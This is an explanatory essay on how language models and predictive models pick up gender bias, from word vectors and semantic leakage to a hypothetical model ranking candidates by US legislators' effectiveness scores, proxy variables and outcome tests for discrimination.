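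Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the loop on a real but very small language model with half a billion weights. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. Then they gave it the opening of each biography, had it write the rest, trained it further on the results and repeated the process five times. The model had written about half of the typical text.

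To measure bias, they asked the model to identify people's professions from other, human-written biographies and compared its success rates for women and men. Their index of the difference (an average of squared gaps, so the units mean little) rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The changes followed existing stereotypes, with the model becoming relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

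Meanwhile, the model's perplexity, a standard measure of next-word prediction on which lower is better, fell from 16.07 to 10.55. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, and models predict their own writing easily. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 42% to 32%, but it barely changed in the first round, when the bias index had already risen to 15.84. This supports the researchers' view that bias can grow before other damage becomes obvious.

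The other results are less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the index rose to 18.82 in two rounds, then fell to 13.45, roughly where it had started. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the model slowed the growth. Proskurina and colleagues also cite earlier work in which keeping enough human text prevented or reduced the general loss of quality from training on model output. Their own experiment can't show how a much larger model trained on a carefully filtered corpus would respond.

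### How an association reaches cases the corpus never contained

A model is useful because it can handle sentences that nobody has written before, which it does by treating similar words in similar ways. Suppose a corpus mentions a comptroller a few times but never uses a pronoun for one. The word appears near "budget", "audit" and "public funds", much as "treasurer" does, so the model learns to represent the two words with similar lists of numbers. If "he" usually follows "treasurer", the model will tend to predict "he" for the comptroller too, although the corpus contains no evidence about the sex of comptrollers.

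Researchers first measured this in word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used vectors built from 840 billion words and word fragments of web text. Each of the 2.2 million vocabulary entries had 300 numbers. Representing so many words with so few numbers forces words to share patterns, and it strengthens associations that are weak in a plain count of which words occur together.

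For each of 50 occupations, researchers calculated how close the word's vector was to those of eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and subtracted its closeness to those of eight male words. The result correlated at 0.90 with women's actual share of the occupation in US labour statistics. The same calculation on names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jesse, correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with the name. Nobody had given the software any labour or census data. But the vectors also put men's names closer to words about careers and women's names closer to words about family, matching associations that psychologists find in people. The method picks up stereotypes as readily as facts about the workforce, and nothing in the numbers distinguishes the two.

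*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared word vectors from different decades of the twentieth century with census data. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with more women had vectors closer to words for women. On average, occupation vectors were closer to words for men, but this gap shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women took up these jobs.

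They then tested whether the vectors, this time from Google News, followed the actual workforce or people's beliefs about it. Online workers had rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. When the researchers used both the ratings and the workforce shares to predict each occupation's gender lean in the vectors, the ratings were still clearly associated with that lean, but the shares no longer were. This suggests that the vectors match stereotypes more closely than they match actual workforce shares. The two predictors overlap a great deal, so the test cannot show that workforce shares have no influence.

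Modern language models represent a word as a list of numbers, which they recalculate each time the word appears to take the surrounding words into account. In principle, "plumber" in "she is a plumber" can have a different representation from "plumber" on its own. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this by training a small Dutch model from scratch on 508 books and saving copies during training. For each copy, they checked whether a simple classifier could use these numbers to tell words for women from words for men. Its accuracy began at chance, reached 68% after two passes through the books and levelled off above 92% after about twenty. The classifier reached 77% using only the most informative number in each list, but removing that number from the full list made almost no difference to its accuracy. Information about gender had spread across the whole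 representation, so a developer could not delete it from any one place.

The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The woman is a plumber". The numbers for "plumber" often stayed on the male side. The model generally did much better when the person's sex matched the stereotype for the job, and job titles that Dutch speakers use for both sexes tended to be represented as male even when the subject was explicitly female. Klein and colleagues looked along only one direction in the model's representations, so the missing information could be elsewhere in them, and 26 million words is a tiny corpus by current standards. A larger model would probably handle such a short sentence better.

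Words other than job titles can also be enough to skew a model's predictions by gender. In Sabir and Sharma (2025), *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, an OpenAI model from 2019 completed the sentence "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by" and gave "her" a 53% share against "him". When the researchers replaced "the chef" with "someone", leaving "recipe" and "crafted" but no occupation, the share for "her" rose to 65%.

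A model can even apply an association to a person who has nothing to do with it. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, October 2026) studies semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt shifts the answer towards that word's meaning. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may guess that he drives a school bus. To test whether such answers were just poor inferences about the man himself, the researchers told models that Henry likes koalas and asked for Michael's favourite food. The mention of koalas still influenced the answer in all nine models, and in four of them the influence was stronger than when the question was about Henry.

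A further experiment used 124 things with a female or male stereotype, such as cosmetics shops and hardware shops. In one version of the prompt, a person was involved with the thing, for example by shopping there. In another, the person only encountered it, for example by walking past. The model was asked for the person's likely gender, which neither version reveals. It answered "female" 14.2% of the time for a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street, and 34.8% of the time when the person only encountered something with a female association. Across female and male associations, an encounter shifted the answers 73% as much as involvement did.

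Chen and colleagues found nearly the same proportion, 81%, when they skipped the question and looked at the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. They could do this only for the four models that had been pretrained but not post-trained, so the effect does not depend on post-training. The study covered nine models: four small open ones, each with and without post-training, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. None was among the strongest available when the study appeared. The prompts were also very short. A full page about a candidate would include hundreds of other details, and the experiment doesn't show how much influence one shop would keep among them.

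Whether leakage is a mistake depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Stories that mention a cosmetics shop may well contain more women than other stories, and if so, "she" is a better guess about the next word. It is a poor guess about a real person who walks past the shop, because their route to work isn't evidence of their sex. Pretraining rewards accurate guesses about text, but people then use the model to make predictions about real people. If a party gives the model a biography that mentions a candidate's rented office above a nail salon, it wants a prediction about the candidate, not about what usually happens in stories with nail salons.

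### Do models copy their data?

People often say that a model copies its training data. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The words "I have become a student" don't reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use "diventata" for a woman or "diventato" for a man. The systems had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form occurred in it.

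Averaged over the words studied, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of the occurrences, depending on the language. The main system often chose the form that was less common in the data, which it would not have done if it had copied the data word by word. In 173 of the 197 cases where it wrote a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer one in the data. The proportions in French and Italian were similar.

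The system used the speaker's voice to choose between masculine and feminine forms. When Conti and colleagues masked the parts of a recording that had most influenced the choice, the gender reversed in 37% to 47% of cases. The most influential word was often "I". Masking reversed feminine forms much more often than masculine ones (61% against 19% in Spanish), which suggests that the system used the masculine by default and wrote a feminine form only when there was evidence for it in the voice. It gave women the right form 77% to 81% of the time and men 91% to 94%. The researchers do not recommend guessing gender from voices, since some people's voices will mislead the system.

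The result conflicts with the slogan but is consistent with the training loss. Like language models, these systems were trained with cross-entropy, which rewards matching the frequencies in each context, and here the context includes the speaker's voice. The masculine "diventato" accounts for 57% of the combined occurrences of "diventato" and the feminine "diventata" in the data, but 57% is the best estimate only for a system that has no other information. For one recording of a woman, the system gave "diventata" a probability of 99%.

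The researchers replaced the information from the audio with zeros to see what the system would prefer without a voice. Its average preference for the masculine was then 74% to 81%, higher than the 68% to 71% in the data, even though the system didn't follow the counts for individual words. The system was never trained on blank audio, so these percentages show its default without that information rather than what it learned to do by minimizing the loss.

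A different design trained on the same dataset did not amplify the skew. Without the audio, it preferred the masculine form 63% to 64% of the time, slightly less than the data would suggest. With the audio restored, however, it relied more on its default and less on the voice than the first design did, and it gave women the right form only 39% to 50% of the time. It was therefore less accurate for women than the first design, even though its masculine default was weaker.

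## What would a model trained on past legislators learn?

Before training starts, the developer of the legislator model has to choose whose records to include, which label to predict and which columns to keep. Depending on these choices, a model using figures from the real Congress would rank a woman newcomer above, level with or below an otherwise identical man. The model is an illustration, but the data for it exist, because political scientists have scored the work of House members in every Congress since 1973.

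### If the label is "held office"

A model that predicts who has held office measures how closely people resemble past officeholders, which favours men. At the start of 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, women were 28% of the voting members of Congress and 51% of Americans aged 25 and over. A man was therefore about 2.7 times as likely as a woman to be a member (72/49 divided by 28/51). Almost everyone's chance is tiny, but the party only needs a ranking, and a model given only people's sex will rank every man above every woman.

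The gap is wider when older records are included. Women are 3.5% of everyone who has ever served, so if about half of adults were women throughout, men were nearly 28 times as likely to serve. If the training data stopped in 1916, before any woman had served, the model would minimize its loss by giving every woman a probability of zero.

Good Authority's *It's 2025. Why doesn't Congress reflect America's population?* (2025) points out that legal and other barriers kept women from voting and running for office before the twentieth century. The table of past legislators doesn't record those barriers, so it would look the same if no woman had wanted the job.

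Adding earlier careers and offices to the data would probably reduce the model's weight on sex, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the barriers women faced, because for much of American history they could rarely win lower offices either. The developer could instead compare winners only with losing candidates. Sex would then predict success only to the extent that it affected the election itself, and the data would exclude women whom parties never put on the ballot.

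### How the Legislative Effectiveness Score works

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman developed the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which compares members only with each other, not with people who never had the chance to serve. In *When Are Women More Effective Lawmakers Than Men?* (2013), Volden, Wiseman and Wittmer used it to study all 138,246 bills introduced in the House from 1973 to 2008.

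The score follows each member's bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee (such as a hearing), action beyond committee, passage by the House, and becoming law. A commemorative bill, such as one that renames a building, has a weight of 1. A bill with an end-of-year write-up in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a reference work on Congress, has a weight of 10, and any other bill has a weight of 5.

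For member i at stage s, the weighted count is

W(i,s) = 1 × commemorative bills + 5 × substantive bills + 10 × significant bills

If T(s) is the sum of these counts over all N members, the member's score for that Congress is

LES(i) = (N/5) × [W(i,1)/T(1) + W(i,2)/T(2) + W(i,3)/T(3) + W(i,4)/T(4) + W(i,5)/T(5)]

Each fraction is the member's share of the House total at that stage. Members' shares add up to 1 at each stage and to 5 across the five stages, so multiplying by N/5 makes the average score 1 in every Congress.

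Because few bills get far, each success at a later stage adds more to a member's score. Of the 138,246 bills introduced, 5,907 became law, an average of about 7,680 introductions and 328 laws per Congress. In a House of 435 members, if all bills had the same weight, introducing one would add about 0.011 to a member's score. If the bill became law, that final stage alone would add another 0.27.

The score is also relative, so a member who does the same work in two Congresses will score lower in the one where colleagues passed more bills. A model trained on these scores therefore learns to predict a member's share of the lawmaking rather than how much lawmaking the member did.

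### What the scores show about women

Volden and colleagues fitted a linear regression, one of the simplest predictive models, to 6,154 observations, each of which is one member in one Congress. A linear regression gives every column a weight and adds up the results. Some of the terms were:

0.107 × female + 1.918 × committee chair + 0.587 × majority party + 0.490 × previous score

A woman's predicted score was 0.107 higher than that of a man who matched her in every other column, including seniority, ideology, race, service in a state legislature and share of the vote. The difference is about 10% of the average score, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.18.

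The advantage was clearest in the minority party, where women scored 0.135 higher than comparable men, or about 33% of the minority-party average of 0.404. Majority-party women scored 0.076 higher, which is about 5% of their party's average of 1.451 and too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the two groups looks larger in percentages than in points because minority-party members have a much lower average. Volden and colleagues suggest that women do more to build coalitions across party lines, which helps most when a member's own party lacks the votes.

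The main regression leaves out members in their first term because they have no previous score. The party in our example wants to compare newcomers, so it would have to apply weights learned from experienced members to people who have never served.

The 2013 study compares one small group of newcomers, the Democrats who entered the House in 1993 and won re-election. In their first term, the women averaged 0.246 and the men 0.263, which is not a significant difference. In the next Congress, after the Democrats had lost their majority, the women averaged 0.479 and the men 0.257. The comparison covers few people from a single election, but it does not support adding 0.107 to a woman's predicted score in her first term.

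Volden and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each stage, using simple counts of bills. A developer could use any of these counts as the label.

| Label | Minority-party women compared with similar men | Majority-party women compared with similar men |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 5% more, not significant | 17% more |
| Bills that got beyond committee | 28% more | No significant difference |
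| Bills that became law | 33% more | No significant difference |

Another common label is the hit rate, the share of a member's bills that become law. A majority-party woman who introduces 17% more bills than a man and gets the same number enacted has a hit rate about 15% lower than his. Volden and colleagues think this is one likely reason an earlier study by Jeffrey Lazarus and Amy Steigerwalt found women less effective. The developer's choice of label can make majority-party women look better than men, equal to them or worse, even when the members and bills are the same.

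### How committee chairs reverse the result

The 0.107 advantage compares women with men in the same positions, but women and men have not held those positions equally often. Suppose that 7% of the men and 1% of the women in a hypothetical House chair committees. Chairing committees raises the men's average score by 0.07 × 1.918 and the women's by 0.01 × 1.918, a difference of 0.115. This is more than 0.107, so the average woman scores 0.008 lower than the average man, even though a woman scores higher than a man in the same position. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

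A gap of 0.008 is negligible, and given the margin of error around 0.107, it could easily be reversed. The real gap in chairs was larger. Volden, Wiseman and Wittmer's summary of their study for the London School of Economics reports that about 10% of majority-party men chaired committees between 1973 and 2008, compared with 2% of majority-party women. At 1.916 points per chair (the weight in the regression that separates the parties), that difference amounts to 0.153 points, twice the 0.076 advantage of majority-party women. If nothing else differed, the average majority-party woman would score about 0.08 lower than the average majority-party man.

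Seniority widens the gap further. In the main regression, a sixth-term member scores about 0.07 higher than a similar fourth-term member. Women had served fewer terms on average, partly because they made up at most 15% of the House until 2005.

### Why deleting the sex column can make things worse

A developer who worries about discrimination might delete the column for sex. To see what happens, suppose women hold 20% of the seats in the invented House, and only sex and chairing a committee affect scores. The developer trains the model on different sets of columns and uses it to compare two newcomers, a woman and a man who have never chaired a committee.

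| Columns in the model | Average prediction for women minus men | Prediction for the woman newcomer minus the man |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Sex and committee chair | −0.008 | +0.107 |
| Committee chair only | −0.114 | 0 |

Without the sex column, the model can no longer adjust its predictions for women doing better than men in the same positions. It still gives a chair almost the same weight, 1.899 instead of 1.918, and about 97% of the chairs are men. The gap between the average predictions for women and men therefore grows from 0.008 to 0.114. The two newcomers now tie because the model has no information that distinguishes them, so in this example deleting the column also hurts women in the comparison that the party cares about.

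Chairing a committee is a proxy for sex here, although it also affects lawmaking. Route Fifty's *State Legislatures—And Careers—Are Shaped by Gender Bias* (2018) describes a similar imbalance in a study of 25,000 state legislators, where women held fewer committee chairs and party leadership posts than their share of seats would predict. The study concluded that women's own choices did not fully explain the gap between men's and women's careers.

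Deleting the sex column can also fail when the label itself is biased. Suppose that journalists rate members and take 0.2 points off every woman's rating for no good reason. The developer deletes the sex column but keeps a column for membership in a women's bar association. 40% of the women and none of the men belong to it. If women again hold 20% of seats, the model gives membership a weight of −0.17. Women who belong to the association still lose the full 0.2 points compared with a fair rating, while everyone else, including men, loses about 0.03.

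Something similar happened at Amazon, which built the closest real counterpart to the legislator model. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team there began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The software learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

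Amazon edited the software to treat those terms as neutral, but could not guarantee that the software would stop using other proxies for sex. According to Dastin, it also favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". These verbs are much harder to remove than the name of a women's college, because men and women both use them to describe real work and nobody would list them as words that reveal sex.

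According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the problem was discovered in 2015 and the project ended in early 2017 because of the risk of further discrimination. The Reuters report, which relies on unnamed people who knew about the project, adds that the tool's results were almost random, so it may have been useless even apart from its bias.

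Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software which looks for CVs like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Training a model on the "held office" label has a similar effect. A developer who instead trained a hiring model on engineers' later performance would face the same questions about position and seniority that arise with legislators.

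A developer can adjust the label for a member's position instead of deleting the sex variable. Volden and Wiseman's research group, the Center for Effective Lawmaking, does this when it assesses sitting members. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) gives each member a benchmark, the average score of members with the same majority or minority status, seniority and chair position. It rates members who beat their benchmark by at least 50% as exceeding expectations. That takes a score of about 3.7 for a member whose benchmark is 2.47, the average for House committee chairs in that Congress, and about 0.83 for one whose benchmark is 0.55, the average for the minority party.

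With a label based on the benchmark, a woman without a chair no longer scores lower than a man just because he has one. But the adjustment also hides any unfairness in how chairs are assigned. If party leaders pass over an able woman, the benchmark compares her fairly with other members who have no chair, but it doesn't count the laws she might have passed with one.

### How the answer changes with the years in the data

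Drift is a change over time in the relationship between the columns and the label. Volden and colleagues looked for it by fitting their regression separately to two periods.

| Column | Weight in the 1970s and 1980s | Weight in the 1990s and 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-party woman | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Minority-party woman | 0.082 | 0.211 |
| Committee chair | 1.219 | 2.420 |
| Previous score | 0.646 | 0.375 |
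| Distance from the ideological centre of the House | 0.264 | −0.301 |

The rise for minority-party women is statistically significant. The fall for majority-party women is not, and neither of their weights differs significantly from zero, so the apparent loss of their advantage could be chance. However, regressions for individual Congresses also suggest a loss. Majority-party women did better than comparable men in all but one Congress before 1987, but worse in eight of eleven from 1987 on. Volden and colleagues attribute the change to growing division between the parties, which made cooperation with the other side less useful to a party that could pass bills alone.

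The weight for ideology changed sign between the two periods. A model trained on the earlier period would rank candidates far from the political centre higher, and one trained on the later period would rank moderates higher. A developer who pooled all the years would get a weight near zero (−0.132 in the full regression, not significant), which describes neither period well.

Another difficulty is that a party choosing candidates doesn't know whether it will win a majority. With the later weights, a woman's predicted advantage over a comparable man is 0.211 if her party loses the House and almost nothing if it wins. The party would have to forecast the election before it could use the model to compare its candidates.

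Volden and Wiseman, in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate* (2018), extended the data to 2015 and added the Senate. In the House, minority-party women still had an advantage (0.117), while the advantage for majority-party women (0.030) was not significant. The weight for a House committee chair was 3.122. It was probably this large in part because the regression left out the previous score, which for a long-serving chair already reflects the benefits of the position. In the Senate, the weight for a chair was only 1.088. If 7% of men and 1% of women held chairs in each chamber, the difference would lower women's average relative to men's by 0.19 points in the House but by only 0.07 in the Senate.

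In the newest scores for a complete Congress, which cover 2023 to early 2025, House majority-party members averaged 1.44 and committee chairs 2.47, about one point more. This suggests that a model using the weight of 2.420 from the 1990s and 2000s would now overestimate how much being a chair adds to a member's score, although a difference between averages is not the same as a regression weight. Volden and Wiseman also found that chairs averaged 1.05 laws each, the fewest since their data begin in 1973. They trace the decline to reforms in the mid-1990s that moved power from committees to party leaders.

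Five of the ten highest-scoring House Democrats, then in the minority, were women. Volden and Wiseman describe this as consistent with their earlier finding about minority-party women. It is weak evidence, because women held more than 40% of the Democratic seats in that House, so four or five women in the top ten would be unsurprising even if sex made no difference. A new regression would be more informative than a top-ten list.

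The label's definition has also changed. Since the 2021–22 Congress, Volden and Wiseman have given members credit when another bill that becomes law includes a substantial part of theirs. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in the 2023–24 Congress. One passed the House and none became law on its own, but 11 became law inside other bills. His score of 6.001, the second highest among House Republicans, would have been far lower under the rules of the 2013 study.

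Volden and Wiseman also made an exception for Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican who introduced 521 funding bills on a single day, none of which went any further. They counted the 521 as one bill. Counting each separately at average weight would have added more than four points to Biggs's score for the introductions alone, enough to put him in the Republican top ten. A developer who combines the old and new scores without checking the scoring rules would train the model on a label whose meaning changes partway through the data.

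### State legislatures give a different answer

State legislators far outnumber members of Congress, so a developer short of data might train on them instead. In *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020) calculated 80,344 scores for members of 97 state chambers between 1987 and 2018. They used the same formula and relied on press coverage to determine which bills counted as significant.

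Women in state legislatures scored 0.039 lower than men with similar seniority, positions and other characteristics. The gap was 0.063 in lower chambers. In upper chambers women scored 0.038 higher, but the evidence for that advantage is weak. Average scores favoured men most in states such as Georgia, Mississippi and Alabama, and were more even or favoured women in others, including Kentucky, Delaware and Vermont. A model trained on all chambers together would learn a small penalty for women and apply it even where women do better.

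The shortfall in lower chambers begins when members introduce bills. Women there introduced about 9% fewer bills than comparable men, after adjusting for importance, but the gap narrowed to about 5% for bills that became law. In upper chambers, women introduced about as many bills as men and got about 6% more of them into law. If committees were disproportionately blocking women's bills, the gap in lower chambers should have widened at the later stages. Bucchianeri and colleagues therefore see little sign of bias against women's bills after they are introduced, although the reason women introduce fewer is not clear from their data.

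Child and colleagues used the same state scores to repeat the 2013 study of Congress. They found no advantage for women in either the majority or the minority party, and in most cases women scored lower than men. The state and congressional results probably don't differ because of how the regressions treated previous scores. The House regression that ran to 2015 left out previous scores, as the state regressions did, and minority-party women still had an advantage.

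This may be because Congress resembles only some state legislatures. Political scientists call a legislature professional if it has long sessions, good pay and plenty of staff. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *High Hurdles* (2025) summarises a study by Robert McGrath, Josh Ryan and Jatia Wrighten in which women were more effective than men in professional state legislatures, despite receiving less valuable committee seats. The researchers argue that because barriers to entry there are high, the women who reach office are more skilled. VCU News' *Are women better lawmakers than men?* (2025) reports that women in less professional legislatures struggle to overcome weaker committee assignments and entrenched sexism. Congress is highly professional, so an advantage for women there fits this pattern.

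Researchers also disagree about how women's scores change as more women win seats. In the upper chambers that Bucchianeri and colleagues studied, women did better relative to men where they held more of the seats, though the evidence was weak. *How Do Women and Men Respond to More Women in the Legislature?* (Center for Effective Lawmaking, 2026) describes a newer study by Emma Schroeder of 49 state legislatures, which found women more effective than men in upper chambers with relatively few women. A developer projecting the model to future legislatures with more women would get opposite predictions from these two studies.

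Schroeder's study also shows that the comparison between women and men depends on which work the label counts. In upper chambers with more women, women were the main sponsors of fewer bills than men. When Schroeder included bills that members had cosponsored, or formally supported after a colleague proposed them, women contributed to more bills than men in both upper and lower chambers. The Legislative Effectiveness Score gives no credit for cosponsoring, so a model trained on it would learn nothing from that work.

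## Is the record of past legislators a fair measure of ability?

Everyone with a Legislative Effectiveness Score has won an election. The scores are therefore selective labels, which are outcomes that exist only for people who were chosen. Nobody knows how the losing candidates would have done. If women had to be better than men to win, the women in the data would outscore the men even if women and men who wanted the job were equally able. The score may also miss some of a member's work or credit it to someone else.

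### Why elected women might outperform elected men

Jackie Robinson, the first African American to play Major League Baseball, had to be exceptionally good to get past the racial discrimination of the time. Anzia and Berry (2011) argue in *The Jackie (and Jill) Robinson Effect* that, similarly, if voters are biased against women, only the most talented and hardest-working women will win seats in Congress. Even without biased voters, if women expect discrimination or underrate themselves, only the most qualified will run.

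Anzia and Berry could not measure talent directly, so they looked at what members achieved. Their data covered federal spending programmes from 1984 to 2004, excluding defence and entitlements, according to the University of Chicago's *Women in Congress outperform men on some measures, Harris School study finds*. They compared years when a woman represented a district with years when a man represented the same district. Women secured roughly 9% more discretionary spending, or about $49 million a year. In a working paper, Anzia and Berry (2007) had put the difference at 12 to 19%, so its exact size is less certain than its direction. Women also sponsored about three more bills per Congress than men and cosponsored about 26 more, compared with an average of 18 bills sponsored per member, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Jackie (and Jill) Robinson effect*.

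An invented example shows how the theory works. Equal numbers of women and men run for office, and in both groups quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Men win if their quality is at least 50, but women need at least 60. Half of the men win, and their average quality is 75. 40% of the women win, and their average is 80. The elected women are better on average than the elected men, although the two groups of candidates were equally good.

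A model trained on these winners to predict quality from sex alone would predict five points more for a woman than for a man. That difference is correct among winners, but the average candidate of either sex has a quality of 50. The data also include men with a quality between 50 and 60 but no women in that range, because those women lost and have no record of how they would have performed in office.

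According to *Capitol Hill's Heroines* in The Wilson Quarterly, Anzia and Berry think that women's average performance would fall if the barriers were removed, and that electing more women would probably not make Congress more effective. In the invented example, removing the double standard would help a little. Voters would have to set a single bar for everybody at 55 to fill the same number of seats.

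| | Women who win | Men who win | Average elected woman | Average elected man | Average of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women need 60, men need 50 | 40% | 50% | 80 | 75 | 77.2 |
| Everyone needs 55 | 45% | 45% | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

The women's advantage disappears, but the legislature improves slightly because women between 55 and 60 replace men between 50 and 55.

Women who run for office win about as often as men, but this doesn't show that discrimination against women in politics is over. Many scholars have concluded that it is, according to a remark by Anzia and Berry quoted in Chicago magazine. In the example, if women with a quality below 20 decide not to run, 40 out of every 80 women candidates win, the same rate as for men, even though women still need a quality of 60. Research cited in *Gendered Perceptions of Legislative Influence* (Kaslovsky, Koch and Olson, 2025)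 suggests that women candidates do tend to be more qualified than men running for the same position.

Anzia and Berry also looked at women who had faced lower or higher barriers than most. Widows who took over their late husbands' seats did not outperform men, possibly because they had bypassed the usual selection. Women from more conservative districts, where voters may be more biased, had an even larger spending advantage. Both results fit the theory, but widows who never planned a political career differ from other congresswomen in more ways than how they reached office.

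### What a gap between averages can show

Anzia and Berry's reasoning is a form of the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in the 1950s. Becker's *Nobel Lecture* (1993) explains the test with mortgages. Researchers usually check whether banks reject Black applicants more often than similar White ones. Becker thought they should instead compare the profits on the loans banks make to each group. A bank that discriminates will accept marginal White applicants and turn down Black applicants who are just as good, so its loans to Black borrowers should be more profitable.

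The test can mislead because it compares averages over everyone who won, while discrimination affects the candidates who narrowly win or narrowly lose. Suppose voters elect any woman or man with a quality of at least 50, and every winner has a quality of either 55 or 85. Half the winning men are at each level, so the men average 70. Three-quarters of the winning women are at 85, so the women average 77.5. This gap of 7.5 points is larger than the gap of 5 in the example with a double standard, even though the voters here did not discriminate.

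Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. They directly estimated how suspicious police had to be before searching a driver, instead of relying on how often searches found contraband.

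Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer a simpler remedy in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, which lists Anzia and Berry's paper among the uses of the outcome test. They combine the outcome test with the benchmark test, which compares how often each group is chosen. They prove that if women win less often than men and the women who win perform better, then women faced a higher bar, provided that women's share of the people at each quality level doesn't switch between rising and falling as quality increases. In the example with bars of 50 and 60, women are half of the candidates at every level, so the condition holds and the conclusion is correct.

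The following candidates break the condition.

| Quality | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 60% |
| 55 | 30% | 10% |
| 85 | 30% | 30% |

In an example where equal numbers of women and men run, women are 60% of the candidates at the lowest level, 25% in the middle and 50% at the top. If everyone has to clear a bar of 50 to win, 60% of the men win, with an average score of 70, and 40% of the women win, with an average of 77.5. Women's lower win rate and the higher average among those who win both wrongly suggest that women face a higher bar, when the bar is the same for everyone.

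Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly held in data on loans, law students, bail and police searches. They did not check it for legislators, and it isn't obvious whom to count as a potential legislator. Among all adults, women are much less likely than men to reach Congress, so the tests give the same result, that women face a higher bar. But women who run win about as often as men who run, so if only candidates are counted, the tests give different results and the proof supports no conclusion. Counting all adults fits Anzia and Berry's theory better, because it includes women whom parties never recruited and women who doubted their own qualifications, but it also includes people who don't want the job.

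The outcome test also requires researchers to measure something the people making the choice wanted. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of peer review, calls its method only "inspired by" Gaebler and Goel's, partly because it uses later outcomes as stand-ins for what the decision-makers value. A bank wants its loans to make money, but voters may not want more federal spending. The Show-Me Institute's *Are Women Better Legislators Than Men?* objects that many people would call a legislator successful for reducing that spending.

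Voters may not select for skill at lawmaking either. *Good lawmakers go to Congress because they choose to run* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which highly effective state legislators were nearly twice as likely as less effective ones to end up in Congress. This was mainly because they were more willing to run, not because voters rewarded their skill. If voters don't select for that skill, their bias against women would produce congresswomen who are unusually good at winning elections, but not necessarily at passing laws. This objection applies less to the other part of Anzia and Berry's theory, that only the most qualified women run.

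### Talent, style or effort

Volden and colleagues credit women's coalition-building instead. They argue that men in the minority party more often obstruct the majority, while women more often look for allies in it. In one of their examples, two New York Democrats, Carolyn Maloney and Charles Schumer, each introduced a bill on war crimes in 1993–94, when their party controlled the House. Both bills stalled in the same subcommittee. After the Republicans took over, Schumer dropped the subject, while Maloney won support from both parties and got a war crimes bill enacted.

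Among the Democrats who entered the House in 1993, women's advantage appeared only after their party lost its majority. If it came only from the barriers women had overcome, it should have been present from their first day in office. The delay therefore favours the style explanation, although the resulting gap between women and men was only weakly significant. Talent might also matter more in the minority, where members can't rely on party leaders to gather votes.

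Volden and colleagues did not measure coalition-building directly and call its role a conjecture. Other researchers disagree about whether women and men work differently. Volden and colleagues cite a survey in which women in state legislatures reported spending more time than men building coalitions, and another study in which women and men in Arizona and California described similar strategies.

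Later research raises problems for the style explanation. FREE Policy Briefs' *Would Electing More Women Make the U.S. Congress Less Polarized?* (2024) describes a study which concluded that members cooperate mostly because of common interests rather than gender. Republican women were ideologically closer to the Democrats than Republican men were, but Democratic women were further from the Republicans than Democratic men were. If common interests drive cooperation, only Republican women should find it easier than the men in their party to work with the other party. Yet Volden and colleagues found that women's advantage depended on whether their party was in the minority, not on which party it was.

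The other problem is that women in the majority party had no clear advantage. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Published and Forthcoming Papers* summarises research by Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman on Congress from 1973 to 2016. Members who drew more of their cosponsors from the opposing party were much more successful, whether they were in the majority or the minority. If women are better at attracting such support, it should have helped majority-party women too, so something else must explain their results.

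The case for selection has become stronger. In research that the Center also summarises, Sean Theriault, Jared Hrebenar and Isabel Reyna studied House members who had won their seats by defeating an incumbent, which fewer than 10% of challengers do. Early in their careers, these members were 43% more effective than those who had won an open seat. This comparison is not between men and women, but it suggests that a harder route into office produces better lawmakers. The researchers suspect that defeating an incumbent and making laws both require skill at building coalitions. If they are right, talent and style are compatible explanations, because a high barrier would select the people who are best at building coalitions.

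McGrath, Ryan and Wrighten also use selection to explain women's success in professional state legislatures, but those legislatures' larger staffs could also explain it, by helping members make up for weak committee seats. That would fit McGrath's remark, quoted in George Mason University's *Study* (2025), that poor assignments become "real barriers" where resources are scarce.

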